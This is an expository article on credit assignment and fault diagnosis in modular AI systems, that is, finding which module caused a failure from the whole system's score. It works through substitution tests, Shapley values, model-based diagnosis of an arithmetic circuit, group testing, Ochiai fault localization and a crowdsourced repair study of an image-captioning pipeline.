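# Finding the faulty module in a learned AI system from its overall performance

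## What the overseer sees, and what it means for a module to be at fault

Many AI systems consist of several parts, each of which has learned its own task and passes its result to the next. For example, an application that identifies cat breeds in photographs may use one model to draw a box around the cat and another to judge the breed from the contents of the box. Engineers build driving systems and teams of language-model agents in a similar way, and researchers divide even a single neural network into components that feed one another. A module is a part with its own input and output. The overseer is the developer, auditor or automatic training process that must judge and correct the whole system. Often the overseer has only an end-to-end score, which measures how well the whole system did but not how well each module did.

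Suppose the cat application gets a photograph wrong. The detector may have drawn its box around a cushion, or the classifier may have misjudged a correct box, and the score falls by the same amount in both cases. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, recommends drawing the correct box by hand and feeding it to the classifier. The detector is to blame if the answer is now right, and the classifier is to blame otherwise. An engineer who does this for every misclassified photograph learns what fraction of the errors comes from each module. The check requires a correct box and a way to put it into the running system, neither of which the score provides. It also assumes one of several possible meanings of "to blame".

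### The credit-assignment problem

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky gave the name "credit-assignment problem" to the general difficulty of dividing credit for a result among the decisions that produced it. A program playing chess or checkers has a definite criterion of success, because it wins or loses, but each result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky quoted Allen Newell, an early designer of chess programs, who thought it "extremely doubtful" that a bare win, loss or draw holds enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. A win-or-loss result carries at most one bit, and Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions behind it. He argued that giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that machines built that way could solve only weak problems.

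Minsky's example of failure was a program by Friedberg that learned to write very short programs for a simulated computer. A generator produced 64 instructions at random, the computer ran them, and each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. The machine learned to solve some very simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that the credit went to the wrong units. A working program succeeds because of groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, and rewarding instructions individually misses this. Anyone looking for a faulty module must also choose the unit to assess before measuring anything.

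Later researchers split the problem in two. *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Tavakoli) defines structural credit assignment as dividing credit for an action's outcome among the components or internal decisions that may have produced the action. Temporal credit assignment divides credit for the outcome of a sequence among the actions in it. After a lost game of checkers, temporal credit assignment means finding the move that lost the game, and structural credit assignment means finding the part of the program that led it to choose that move, such as the part that looks ahead or the part that values positions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s dealt with the temporal side by learning to predict. *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019) recounts that the program adjusted its valuation of a position to match the valuations it reached by looking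 further ahead, so it could learn at every move without waiting for the end of the game.

The distinction between finding the action that mattered and finding the module that mattered depends partly on how the system is described. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, assigned a separate small decision-maker to each situation a single agent could meet. Each decision-maker had one choice to make, so finding the action that mattered became finding the decision-maker that mattered. In a team of language-model agents, the two problems already overlap because an agent usually acts several times in a run, and a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore scores its methods separately on identifying the agent at fault and the step at which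 the run went wrong.

### What an overseer may have to work with

An overseer who has only scores has the least to work with. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes an eight-agent pipeline that helps people formulate prompts, and acknowledges that no measure of what the user receives can be traced to a particular agent, since each agent consumes the output of the one before. Its developers had to look in the logs for evidence about individual agents, and found it for three of the eight. An overseer with black-box access can choose the inputs and see the final outputs, but not what passes between the modules. This access helps a little. For example, if photographs are cropped tightly around the cat, the detector has little to get wrong, so the remaining errors point to the classifier.

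The overseer can learn much more if it can swap modules. In a substitution test, it replaces one module's output with a better one, or with a reference output known to be correct, and measures the change in the end-to-end score. Drawing the box by hand is a substitution test. In an ablation, the overseer disables a module or replaces its output with an uninformative one, and measures the same change. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give an example of each. In an invented face-recognition pipeline, replacing the stages' outputs with correct ones, one after another, raises accuracy from 85% to 100%, with the largest gains at face detection (85.1% to 91%) and eye segmentation (91% to 95%). In a spam filter, removing components one after another lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 94%, and features drawn from the email's text account for 3.9 of the 5.9 points.

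Substitution thus measures how much the application would improve if the module were perfect, and ablation measures how much worse it would get with a crude baseline in the module's place. The two results can differ. If a detector is already nearly perfect, substitution would barely improve the application, but the application would fail without the detector.

A trace is the record of what passed between modules during a run. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed agent systems, each entry holds the input a component received, the output it produced, and labels for the component and the step. *SETA* (2026) borrows the practice from distributed software, where engineers follow a request through many independent services to find the one that broke. When the three-agent data pipeline in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) produces no predictions,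 the "Data Engineer" agent may have failed to save a file, the "Modeler" may have chosen an unsuitable algorithm, or the "Analyst" may have made an error in the final stage. A separate model assigns credit, and it needs the transcripts and error messages to distinguish these cases. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) cites earlier tests in which methods that identify the source of a failure from full traces found the decisive step in only about a third of failed runs.

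An overseer may have traces without being able to swap modules, or the reverse. An auditor may receive a company's complete logs but be unable to run anything, while a developer who rents modules from suppliers may be able to swap them without seeing how they reached their outputs. An overseer with both can do a rerun, which means running the system again from the start or from a saved intermediate state, usually with one thing changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a single step of an agent's run from the same agent and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts.

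An overseer with access to internals can also see a network's weights and the values it computes on the way to its output. The overseer can then treat pieces of one network as modules and substitute or ablate those too. However, the internals do not include a description of what each piece is supposed to do.

### Three meanings of "at fault"

Access determines what an overseer can find out. Which module counts as the culprit is a separate matter, and people who speak of the faulty module may mean at least three things:

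- the module departs from its specification, that is, from the statement of what it should output for a given input;
- the module is a but-for cause of the failure: correcting it alone would have turned the failure into a success;
- repairing the module would recover more performance, over many runs, than repairing any other.

A second pipeline from Ng, for a self-driving car, shows that these can pick out different modules. One module detects other cars, one detects pedestrians, and a planner chooses a path based on their reports. Suppose (the details from here on are invented) that the car swerves too hard in a test. The car detector placed a neighbouring vehicle 60 centimetres from its true position, and its specification allows an error of at most 50. When an engineer feeds in the true position, the car swerves just as hard. The pedestrian detector missed a man half hidden behind a van.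 It met its specification, which covers only pedestrians in full view, but when the engineer supplies the man's position, the planner finds a smooth path. The planner did as well as possible with the reports it had. Across a hundred bad tests, however, a better planner would have fixed 55, a better pedestrian detector 25 and a better car detector 10. So the car detector departed from its specification, the pedestrian detector was the but-for cause of this swerve, and the planner is the module to repair if the team can repair only one.

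By convention, the example counts a module's output as correct if it is the best one possible from the input the module actually received. Ng therefore compares the planner with a human who sees only the detectors' reports, not the camera images. If correcting the planner meant replacing its output with the ideal path, the planner, as the last module, would be a but-for cause of every failure, since a right final output is a success by definition.

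Specifications work well for diagnosing systems whose parts have known functions, such as arithmetic circuits. For learned modules they are nearly always incomplete, and *SETA* warns that a subtle upstream error can cause a failure downstream without violating any specified rule.

Another difficulty is that one failure can have several but-for causes. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* considers an agent that invents a fact and a verifier that should catch it two steps later but does not. Correcting either error would presumably have saved the run. The benchmark names the verifier, because the culprit is defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and the run was still recoverable until the verifier let the fact through. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* defines the culprit as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes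 the failure, which most readers would take to be the invention. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) defines it as a set of steps, each of which is erroneous, is never corrected later and contributes to the failure. The invention qualifies, and the verifier's approval may qualify too. Careful annotators using these different definitions could name different culprits in the same trace, so any accuracy figure for a method that finds culprits applies only to the definition used to measure it.

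Sometimes no module is at fault. Ng describes a driving pipeline in which both detectors and the planner each perform as well as a human given the same input, but the car drives far worse than a human who sees the camera images. The planner needs information that no module supplies, perhaps the position of the lane markings. The remedy is to redesign the pipeline, and a search for the worst module would have gone on indefinitely.

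### A pipeline that succeeds 72% of the time

Let the cat application succeed on 72% of photographs. Write *a* for the share of photographs on which the detector draws a good box, and *b* for the share on which the classifier is right when it gets a good box. If the two modules err independently, and the classifier never rescues a bad box, then

*a* × *b* = 0.72.

A detector at 0.9 with a classifier at 0.8 fits this equation, and so does a detector at 0.8 with a classifier at 0.9, or a detector at 0.75 with a classifier at 0.96. More data of the same kind will not show which pair is right, because even a million photographs would only make the estimate of the product more precise.

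A single substitution test shows which module is weaker. Replacing the detector's boxes with hand-drawn ones sets *a* to 1, so the score becomes *b*. If the score rises to 0.80, the classifier is at 0.8 and the detector is at 0.9. If it rises to 0.90, the figures are reversed. A sample of 400 photographs is enough, because the standard error is then at most two percentage points and the two possible scores are ten points apart.

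Both assumptions matter, however. Suppose the classifier gets the breed right on 40% of the bad boxes, perhaps because a patch of fur is enough. The success rate is then *ab* + 0.4(1 − *a*), which is 0.72 when the detector and classifier are both at 0.8. Hand-drawn boxes raise the score to 0.80. A detector at 0.9 would give the same two scores if the classifier always failed on bad boxes, but the detector here fails twice as often. This is called masking, where other modules make up for a faulty one and the end-to-end score hides the fault, in this case partly.

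Errors that coincide can hide a module's faults more completely. Suppose both modules fail on dark photographs, and the classifier fails on 28% of all photographs even with good boxes, including the 20% on which the detector fails. Hand-drawn boxes then leave the score at 0.72, so the detector appears to have no errors even though it fails on a fifth of the photographs. The substitution test is still correct that a perfect detector would not improve the score. The mistake is to infer the detector's own error rate from that result.

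### Two repairs that work only together

Suppose a version of the application succeeds 60% of the time. The engineers have a better detector, which draws tighter boxes, and a better classifier, which they trained on tight boxes. Installing only the new detector leaves the success rate at 60%, because the old classifier learned from loose boxes and does no better with tight ones. Installing only the new classifier also leaves it at 60%, because the new classifier does no better than the old one on loose boxes. Installing both raises it to 90%. Anyone who tries one repair at a time will conclude that neither module is at fault.

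This is an interaction, where the effect of changing one module depends on the state of another. Its size here is the joint gain minus the two separate gains, 0.30 − 0 − 0 = 0.30. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, warn of this pattern in pipelines of learned models. They also warn that repairing one module can make the whole system worse if a later module has been tuned to suppress the earlier one's errors. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* similarly objects that methods that change one step of an agent's run at a time cannot capture failures to which several steps contribute jointly.

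How much of the gain of 0.30 belongs to each module? If the engineers install the detector first, it adds nothing and the classifier adds 0.30; in the opposite order the credit changes hands. Ng notes a mild form of the same effect in the driving pipeline, where testing the two detectors in a different order can give slightly different results. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing out the winnings of a coalition, removes the dependence on order by averaging. It is a module's average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the modules could be added or repaired. Let *N* be the set of all *n* modules, and let *v*(*S*) be the end-to-end score when the modules in the set *S*, and only those, are repaired. The Shapley value of module *i* is

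φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of modules that does not contain *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of modules in *S*. The second bracket is what repairing *i* adds when the modules in *S* are already repaired. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those modules come before *i*. With two modules there are two orders, each with weight one half, and the detector receives

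φ = ½ (0.60 − 0.60) + ½ (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.15.

The classifier receives the same. The values always add up to the whole gain from repairing everything, in this case 0.30.

An engineer who repairs the detector because its Shapley value is 0.15 will nevertheless gain nothing. The same two values would also come out of a pipeline in which each repair adds 0.15 regardless of the other:

| | Repairs work only together | Repairs add up |
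|---|---|---|
| Neither module repaired | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Detector only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Classifier only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of each module | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Interaction | 0.30 | 0 |

The Shapley value fairly divides a gain that has already been measured, but the four scores in the table are a better guide to what to repair next. Starting from the repaired system and removing one repair at a time would also mislead, in a different way. In the left-hand column, removing either repair lowers the score by 0.30, so the two modules together would seem to account for 0.60 of a gain of 0.30.

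The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A system of *n* modules has 2ⁿ combinations of repaired and unrepaired modules, so eight modules need 256 scores and twenty need more than a million, each averaged over many runs. The usual solution is to sample some of the repair orders at random. *Causal Agent Replay* offers a Shapley estimator for agent runs in which steps interact, though its validation relies on synthetic cases where the true answer was known in advance. Computing the scores also requires a repaired version of each module, or at least a reference output for it. Ng has people make the corrections by hand, and he accepts that some of his procedures do not apply when a module does something people cannot do well themselves.

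## An arithmetic circuit whose parts are known

Diagnosis is easier when each module has an exact specification, and researchers worked out a theory for such systems in the 1980s. Their standard example is a small arithmetic circuit. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) uses it to demonstrate a program that lists the possible faults of a device and then chooses the next measurement.

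The multipliers M1, M2 and M3 pass their results to the adders A1 and A2. The five inputs are *A* = 3, *B* = 2, *C* = 2, *D* = 3 and *E* = 3.

| Module | What it computes | Correct output | Observed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | *X* = *A* × *C* | 6 | not measured |
| M2 | *Y* = *B* × *D* | 6 | not measured |
| M3 | *Z* = *C* × *E* | 6 | not measured |
| A1 | *F* = *X* + *Y* | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | *G* = *Y* + *Z* | 12 | 12 |

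The overseer sees only *F* and *G*, and wants to know which modules could be faulty.

### From wrong outputs to suspects

If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, *F* would be 12. It is 10, so at least one of the three is faulty. {M1, M2, A1} is the first conflict set, meaning a set of modules that cannot all be working, given the observations.

The correct value of *G* gives another conflict set. Suppose M1 and A1 work. Then *X* is 6, and since *X* + *Y* = 10, *Y* must be 4. If M3 and A2 work too, *Z* is 6 and *G* should be 4 + 6 = 10. But *G* is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict set. This argument does not depend on whether M2 works. It requires working out one of A1's inputs from its sum and its other input, which is possible only because the overseer knows exactly what an adder does.

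Any explanation of the failure must include at least one module from each conflict set. M1 is in both, so a fault in M1 alone is enough, and the same goes for A1. M2 is only in the first set and needs a partner from the second, either M3 or A2. That leaves four minimal diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | How it would produce 10 and 12 |
|---|---|
| {M1} | M1 outputs 4, so *F* = 4 + 6 and *G* = 6 + 6 |
| {A1} | A1 adds 6 and 6 and outputs 10 |
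| {M2, M3} | M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8, so *F* = 6 + 4 and *G* = 4 + 8 |
| {M2, A2} | M2 outputs 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and outputs 12 |

The last two are cases of masking, since a second fault hides M2's effect on *G*. The correct output therefore rules out M2 as the only faulty module, but it does not show that M2 works.

Each of the five modules can be working or faulty, which gives 32 combinations. The two outputs rule out only five of them: no fault, M2 alone, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 with A2. The four minimal diagnoses summarise the other 27, because adding faulty modules to a diagnosis never makes it inconsistent with the observations, since a faulty module may still give the right answer on a particular input.

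Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, proved that the same procedure works for any system with a suitable logical description. He defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of modules such that the observations are consistent with those modules being faulty and all others working. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. If a proposed diagnosis missed a conflict set, every module in that set would be presumed working, which contradicts the observations. If it hits them all, the remaining modules contain no conflict set, so they can all be working. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) states the property in the same form.

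Reiter's algorithm finds the hitting sets by growing a tree. For the circuit, it can start with the conflict set {M1, M2, A1} and make one branch for each member. The branches for M1 and A1 stop there, because each also hits the other conflict set, {M1, M3, A1, A2}. M2 does not, so its branch splits again for each member of that set. This produces the hitting sets {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}, along with {M2, M1} and {M2, A1}, which the algorithm discards because they are not minimal. The algorithm finds single faults before double ones, so an overseer who considers larger combinations too improbable can stop early. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that Reiter's original algorithm can miss some diagnoses, and they published a corrected version with a proof.

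### Choosing what to measure next

An overseer who assumes a single fault is left with M1 and A1 as suspects and cannot tell from the outputs which is faulty. M1's output goes only to A1. If M1's output is always 2 too low, then *F* = (*A* × *C* − 2) + *B* × *D*. If A1's output is always 2 too low, then *F* = (*A* × *C* + *B* × *D*) − 2. These expressions are equal for all inputs, and neither fault affects *G*. Trying more inputs through black-box access would therefore not distinguish these two faults, so the overseer needs part of the trace.

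De Kleer and Williams choose the measurement that is expected to leave the least uncertainty about the diagnosis. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that candidate *i* is the true set of faulty modules. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, their program works out the probability of each result, the entropy that would remain after it, and the average.

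In de Kleer and Williams's example, each module is faulty with probability 0.01, independently of the others. After the overseer has seen *F* and *G*, {M1} and {A1} each have a probability of 0.478. *X* is 4 if M1 is faulty and 6 if A1 is, so measuring *X* would separate the two likely candidates. *Y* and *Z* are 6 in both cases, so measuring either would probably change little. On their scale for scoring measurements, where 1 means that a measurement provides no information and lower is better, *X* scores 0.28, *Y* 0.94 and *Z* 0.97.

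If *X* is 6, the probability of {A1} rises to 94%, and the costs of measuring *Y* and *Z* are 0.90 and 0.94, so more measurement looks barely worthwhile. De Kleer and Williams mention a probability of 0.9 as a possible threshold for stopping. An engineer who stopped there would wrongly replace A1, because in their example the faults are in M2, whose output is 2 too low, and A2, whose output is 2 too high. Measuring *Y* gives 4, which proves that M2 and at least one other part are faulty. Measuring *Z* then gives 6, which raises the probability of {M2, A2} to 97%. De Kleer and Williams advise a higher threshold where a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences.

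A measurement can also contradict every diagnosis on the list. Under all four diagnoses, *Y* is either 4 or 6, but Reiter considers the case where it is 5. M2 must then be faulty, but that alone doesn't explain the values of *F* and *G*. Each new diagnosis therefore contains three modules: M2, either M1 or A1, and either M3 or A2.

Most AI pipelines are more like a chain than like this circuit, and de Kleer and Williams also work through a chain of four inverters, each of which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. When the final output is wrong, the best place to measure is the midpoint, which scores 0.31, compared with 0.45 and 0.44 for the points on either side (lower is better). If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as the others, the best place is just after it. In an eight-stage pipeline with one faulty stage, repeated halving would find that stage in three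 checks, provided the engineer can recognise a wrong intermediate value and later stages do not correct it.

### How many tests an overseer needs

An overseer who cannot read intermediate values may still be able to swap modules. Suppose a system has 20 modules, and the overseer has a trusted replacement for each. Testing the modules in groups is quicker than testing them one at a time. The overseer runs the system with ten of the original modules and ten replacements. If it fails, at least one of those ten originals is faulty. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace the idea to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that the US army pool soldiers' blood samples when screening for syphilis. A negative result would clear everyone in the pool at once.

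A counting argument gives the least number of tests that could be enough. If *d* of *n* modules are faulty, there are C(*n*, *d*) possible sets of culprits, where C(*n*, *d*) is the number of ways to choose *d* things from *n*. A series of *T* pass/fail tests has at most 2ᵀ possible patterns of results, and each pattern can point to only one set. So

*T* ≥ log₂ C(*n*, *d*).

If one of 20 modules is faulty, the overseer needs at least five tests, because log₂ 20 is about 4.3. If three are faulty, there are 1,140 possible sets and log₂ 1,140 is about 10.2, so the overseer needs at least 11 tests. The bound holds whether the overseer plans all the tests in advance or chooses each one after seeing the last result.

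With a single fault, five tests are also enough. The overseer can number the modules from 1 to 20 in five-digit binary and, in each test, keep the original modules that have a 1 in a given position. The tests that fail show which digits of the faulty module's number are 1s. With several faults, an overseer who chooses tests one at a time can come close to the bound. *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022) gives a method that needs at most *d* log₂(*n*/*d*) tests plus a number proportional to *d*.

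*The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) shows that the chance of identifying the right set of faults falls exponentially as the number of tests drops below the bound. If three of 20 modules are faulty, there are 1,140 equally likely sets, but eight tests can produce only 256 patterns of results, so no strategy can be right more than about 22% of the time. Earlier deductions lower the bound by one test each time they halve the possibilities. If the overseer of the arithmetic circuit has already narrowed the possibilities to the four minimal diagnoses, the minimum is two tests.

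These figures assume that the replacements are correct and the tests are free of noise. If each result is wrong with probability *q*, the lower bound in *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) is the noise-free bound divided by 1 − *H*(*q*), where *H*(*q*) is the entropy of a single yes-or-no result in bits. An error rate of 10% nearly doubles this bound. For a system that succeeds only some of the time, one reliable pass or fail result may require hundreds of runs. A score with many possible values can carry more than one bit, so the pass/fail bound does not apply to it. The 2026 edition of *Group Testing* covers some testing models with such scores.

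The assumption most likely to fail is that modules do not interact. Group testing requires a test to fail whenever the group contains a faulty module. Suppose M2 is 2 too low, A2 is 2 too high, and the overseer scores only *G*. In a test that keeps both modules, the two errors cancel, *G* is 12 and the test passes, so the overseer would wrongly clear both modules.

### Comparing runs that used different modules

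Software engineers often have neither trusted replacements nor a full specification, but they do have a large set of tests and a record of which parts of the program each test used. Spectrum-based fault localization ranks the parts by how closely their use goes together with failure. *FDG* (2021) describes the counts it needs. For each part, let *e*_f be the number of failing runs that used it, *n*_f the number of failing runs that did not, and *e*_p the number of passing runs that used it. The Ochiai formula, one of the most widely studied ways of combining them, is

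Ochiai = *e*_f / √[(*e*_f + *n*_f)(*e*_f + *e*_p)].

A part's Ochiai score is the geometric mean of the share of failures in which the part ran and the share of the part's runs that failed. It is 1 if the part ran in every failure and no success, and 0 if it ran in no failure. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey, reports experiments in which Ochiai outperformed other ranking formulas. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) still lists it among the formulas in common use.

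The formula applies to modules as well as to lines of code. In an invented question-answering system, a router sends each question to some combination of a search module, a calculator and a translator. Runs 1 to 3 fail, and runs 4 to 6 succeed.

| Module | Failing runs that used it | Passing runs that used it | *e*_f | *n*_f | *e*_p | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
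| Router | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Calculator | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Translator | 3 | 5, 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

The engineer would inspect the search module first, but the ranking shows only a correlation. The search module may work correctly while the router sends it the wrong questions.

Ochiai can also rank modules misleadingly when there is only one fault. Every failing run must then have used the faulty module, because a module that did not run could not have caused the failure. But a module that ran in two of the three failures and in no success would score 0.82, above the router's 0.71, even though it could not be the only faulty module. *Doric* (2018) discusses formulas that avoid this by always ranking the modules that ran in every failure above the rest.

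The record of what ran must also be complete. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* examines tests that stop at their first failed check. The code after that point never runs, so a second fault there can score 0 if no other test reaches it.

Above all, the method needs different runs to use different modules. In the cat application, the detector and the classifier both run on every photograph, so at a success rate of 72% each has an Ochiai score of √0.28 ≈ 0.53, and collecting more photographs would leave them tied. A team of agents that calls on different members for different tasks suits the method much better than a fixed pipeline.

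### When the modules are learned

The circuit diagnosis started from knowing that M1 should output 6. A learned detector comes with no rule that predicts the right box from the pixels, and an overseer cannot infer from a wrong breed label which box the classifier received. Without such predictions, the only conflict set that the overseer can derive from a failure of the cat application is {detector, classifier}. By Reiter's theorem, the minimal diagnoses are then {detector} and {classifier}, the same two candidates the overseer started with. In a pipeline of 20 modules, one wrong final answer would leave 20 single-module diagnoses.

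Learned modules are also rarely completely right or completely wrong. A bounding box may cover 80% of the cat, and in an image-captioning pipeline a slightly wrong list of objects may still lead to a good caption. De Kleer and Williams note that even in analogue electronics, imprecise values make it hard to tell whether two different numbers really conflict. If any imperfection counts as a fault, every module is faulty, so the diagnosis is useless.

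If the overseer instead counts a module as faulty when its output on the given input falls below a chosen threshold, faults become common, which undermines the preference for simple explanations. In the circuit, each module had only a 1% chance of being faulty, so double faults were very rare and the probability of {A1} reached 94% after the measurement of *X*. With a 20% chance, closer to the error rates in the cat application, the same calculation gives {A1} a probability of only 32%.

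Training can also adapt modules to one another's errors, so repairing one can make the whole system worse, as Nushi and colleagues warned. In the circuit, A2 happened to come out 2 too high when M2 came out 2 too low. But a module trained on M2's output might learn to add the missing 2, and installing a perfect M2 would then change *G* from 12 to 14.

Retraining the later module after the repair does not always work. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) shows that improving one learned model can make the next one perform worse, even after retraining. In one of its examples, the later model is linear, so it can only separate cases with a straight boundary, but the better input requires a curved one. In another, the later model could in principle use the better input, but the best solution is now more complex, and there is too little training data to find it.

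## An image-captioning pipeline repaired by hand

People can often recognise a good output from a learned module even when no rule predicts it. Nushi and colleagues relied on this to diagnose a system that writes captions for photographs, one of the winners of a 2015 captioning competition. The system has three modules:

- The visual detector lists words that seem to fit the photograph, each with a confidence score. Its vocabulary is the 1,000 most common words in the training captions.
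- The language model combines these words into sentences and passes on the 500 likeliest. It does not receive the photograph.
- The reranker compares the sentences with the photograph and outputs the best match.

The developers trained each module separately on MSCOCO, a public collection of 160,000 photographs with five human captions each.

### Crowdworkers in place of better modules

Nushi and colleagues picked 1,000 photographs at random, paid crowdworkers to correct the output of one module at a time, and ran the rest of the system on the corrected output. For the detector, workers added missing words and removed wrong ones. For the language model, they removed sentences that were not fluent or described something implausible. They did this without seeing the photograph, because the language model does not take it as input. For the reranker, workers looked at the photograph and the ten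 top-ranked captions in random order and chose up to three. The caption chosen most often became the new caption. Workers also rated every final caption from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if a majority gave it a 4 or a 5.

| Module repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | $450 |
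| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | $1,600 |

All the repairs together cost $1,850, including $250 for the ratings. Repairing the reranker gave the largest gain and cost the least, although the designers had expected repairs to the detector to help more. Repairs to the language model cost the most and hardly helped. Most captions with bad language also had other problems.

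The reranker has an advantage in this test because it is the last module. Workers repair it by choosing the caption they like best, the score measures which captions workers like, and no later module can change the choice. A corrected word list still has to pass through the language model and the reranker. But the reranker's repair can only choose among the captions it receives, and for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found none of the ten suitable. The three repairs together brought the share of satisfactory captions above the remaining 80.8%, which suggests that the earlier repairs gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

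A substitution test also does not measure how hard a module would be to improve. It may not be feasible to build a reranker that matches a majority vote of people. But Nushi and colleagues suggest an easy first change. The reranker often chose sentences containing words to which the detector had given low scores, so they propose giving more weight to the match between the caption and the image.

Correcting only the detector's nouns raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both nouns and verbs. Correcting only the verbs lowered it to 57.1%. That drop is only seven photographs, and the standard error of each share is about 1.5 points, so it could be chance. Individual captions, such as "A woman holding an office", are better evidence that a correct repair can do harm. The detector had been more precise with verbs to begin with, and the language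 model could not always make sensible sentences from the corrected ones.

### Why the gains nearly add up

The three single gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, but the modules could still interact substantially because interactions in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If either a corrected word list or a better choice of sentence would rescue a caption, that caption counts twice in the sum of the single gains and once in the joint gain. A caption that needs all three repairs counts only in the joint gain.

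The following breakdown is invented, but it reproduces all five of the published shares:

| Photographs | Number | Sum of single gains | Joint gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing either the detector or the reranker is enough | 80 | 160 | 80 | −80 |
| Only all three repairs together are enough | 76 | 0 | 76 | +76 |
| Repairing the detector spoils a good caption, and the other repairs restore it | 20 | −20 | 0 | +20 |
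| Only one particular repair is needed | 135 | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| The repairs change nothing | 689 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 275 | 291 | +16 |

Here the repairs interact in 176 photographs, but the effects nearly cancel, leaving a difference of 16 photographs, or 1.6 points. The real number of interactions could be much smaller or larger. An engineer would have to compare the results photograph by photograph to find it.

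The measured benefit of a repair also depends on the score used. CIDEr is an automatic score that measures how closely a caption matches the five that people wrote for the same photograph. Repairing one module at a time raises CIDEr by 0.071 for the detector, 0.006 for the language model and 0.113 for the reranker, a total of 0.190. Repairing all three together raises it by only 0.132, so by this measure the repairs overlap considerably. On Bleu-4, which is based on four-word sequences shared with the human captions, repairing everything scores slightly lower (0.315) than repairing the reranker alone (0.320). Nushi and colleagues treat people's ratings as the main result because automatic scores do not always agree with what people like.

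Three modules allow eight combinations of repairs. The published results cover five and omit the three in which exactly two modules are repaired. Without these results, an engineer cannot calculate the modules' Shapley values or tell which two modules interact.

Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) avoid this gap in *CAFE* by running every combination. Their test system answers questions using retrieved documents. They combined three retrieval settings, including no retrieval, with three language models and a dummy step, either on or off, that never changed the answer. They ran each of the 18 resulting versions on 50 questions, and a separate model graded the answers from 0 to 2. The dummy step had no significant effect, as expected, but retrieval and the choice of model interacted (p = 0.002). Without retrieval, the smallest model's average grade was 0.36 and the largest model's was 1.13,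 and retrieval narrowed the difference. This design compares existing versions of a module, so it needs no human corrections but cannot show how much a perfect module would add.

### The blender and the teddy bear

For a photograph with no blender in it, the captioning system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with a confidence of only 0.57, and the language model had built an odd sentence around the word. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) note in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that this sentence ranked only 108th of the 500 candidates. The reranker chose it anyway, despite the low-confidence word.

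Every module is therefore partly responsible for the error. If "blender" had not been on the list, the system would probably have written something else. A language model with more common sense might have ruled the sentence out, and a better reranker might not have chosen it, although Kästner and colleagues consider the other leading sentences poor too. An annotator who had to blame a single module could justify choosing any of the three.

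In the other example, a correct repair makes the caption worse. The photograph shows a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the original caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The picture contains no computer, so the workers removed that word from the detector's list. They kept "teddy", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses", and the system ran again with each of these words at a confidence of 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the teddy bear.

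Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model gives a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it added a person to wear them. "Glasses" had a confidence of 0.63 in the original list, and Kästner and colleagues suspect that its higher score after the repair made the difference. The detector had made a mistake, but that mistake was not a but-for cause of the bad caption, since correcting it did not produce a good one. The repair also exposed a weakness in the language model that had done no harm while the system gave little weight to the glasses.

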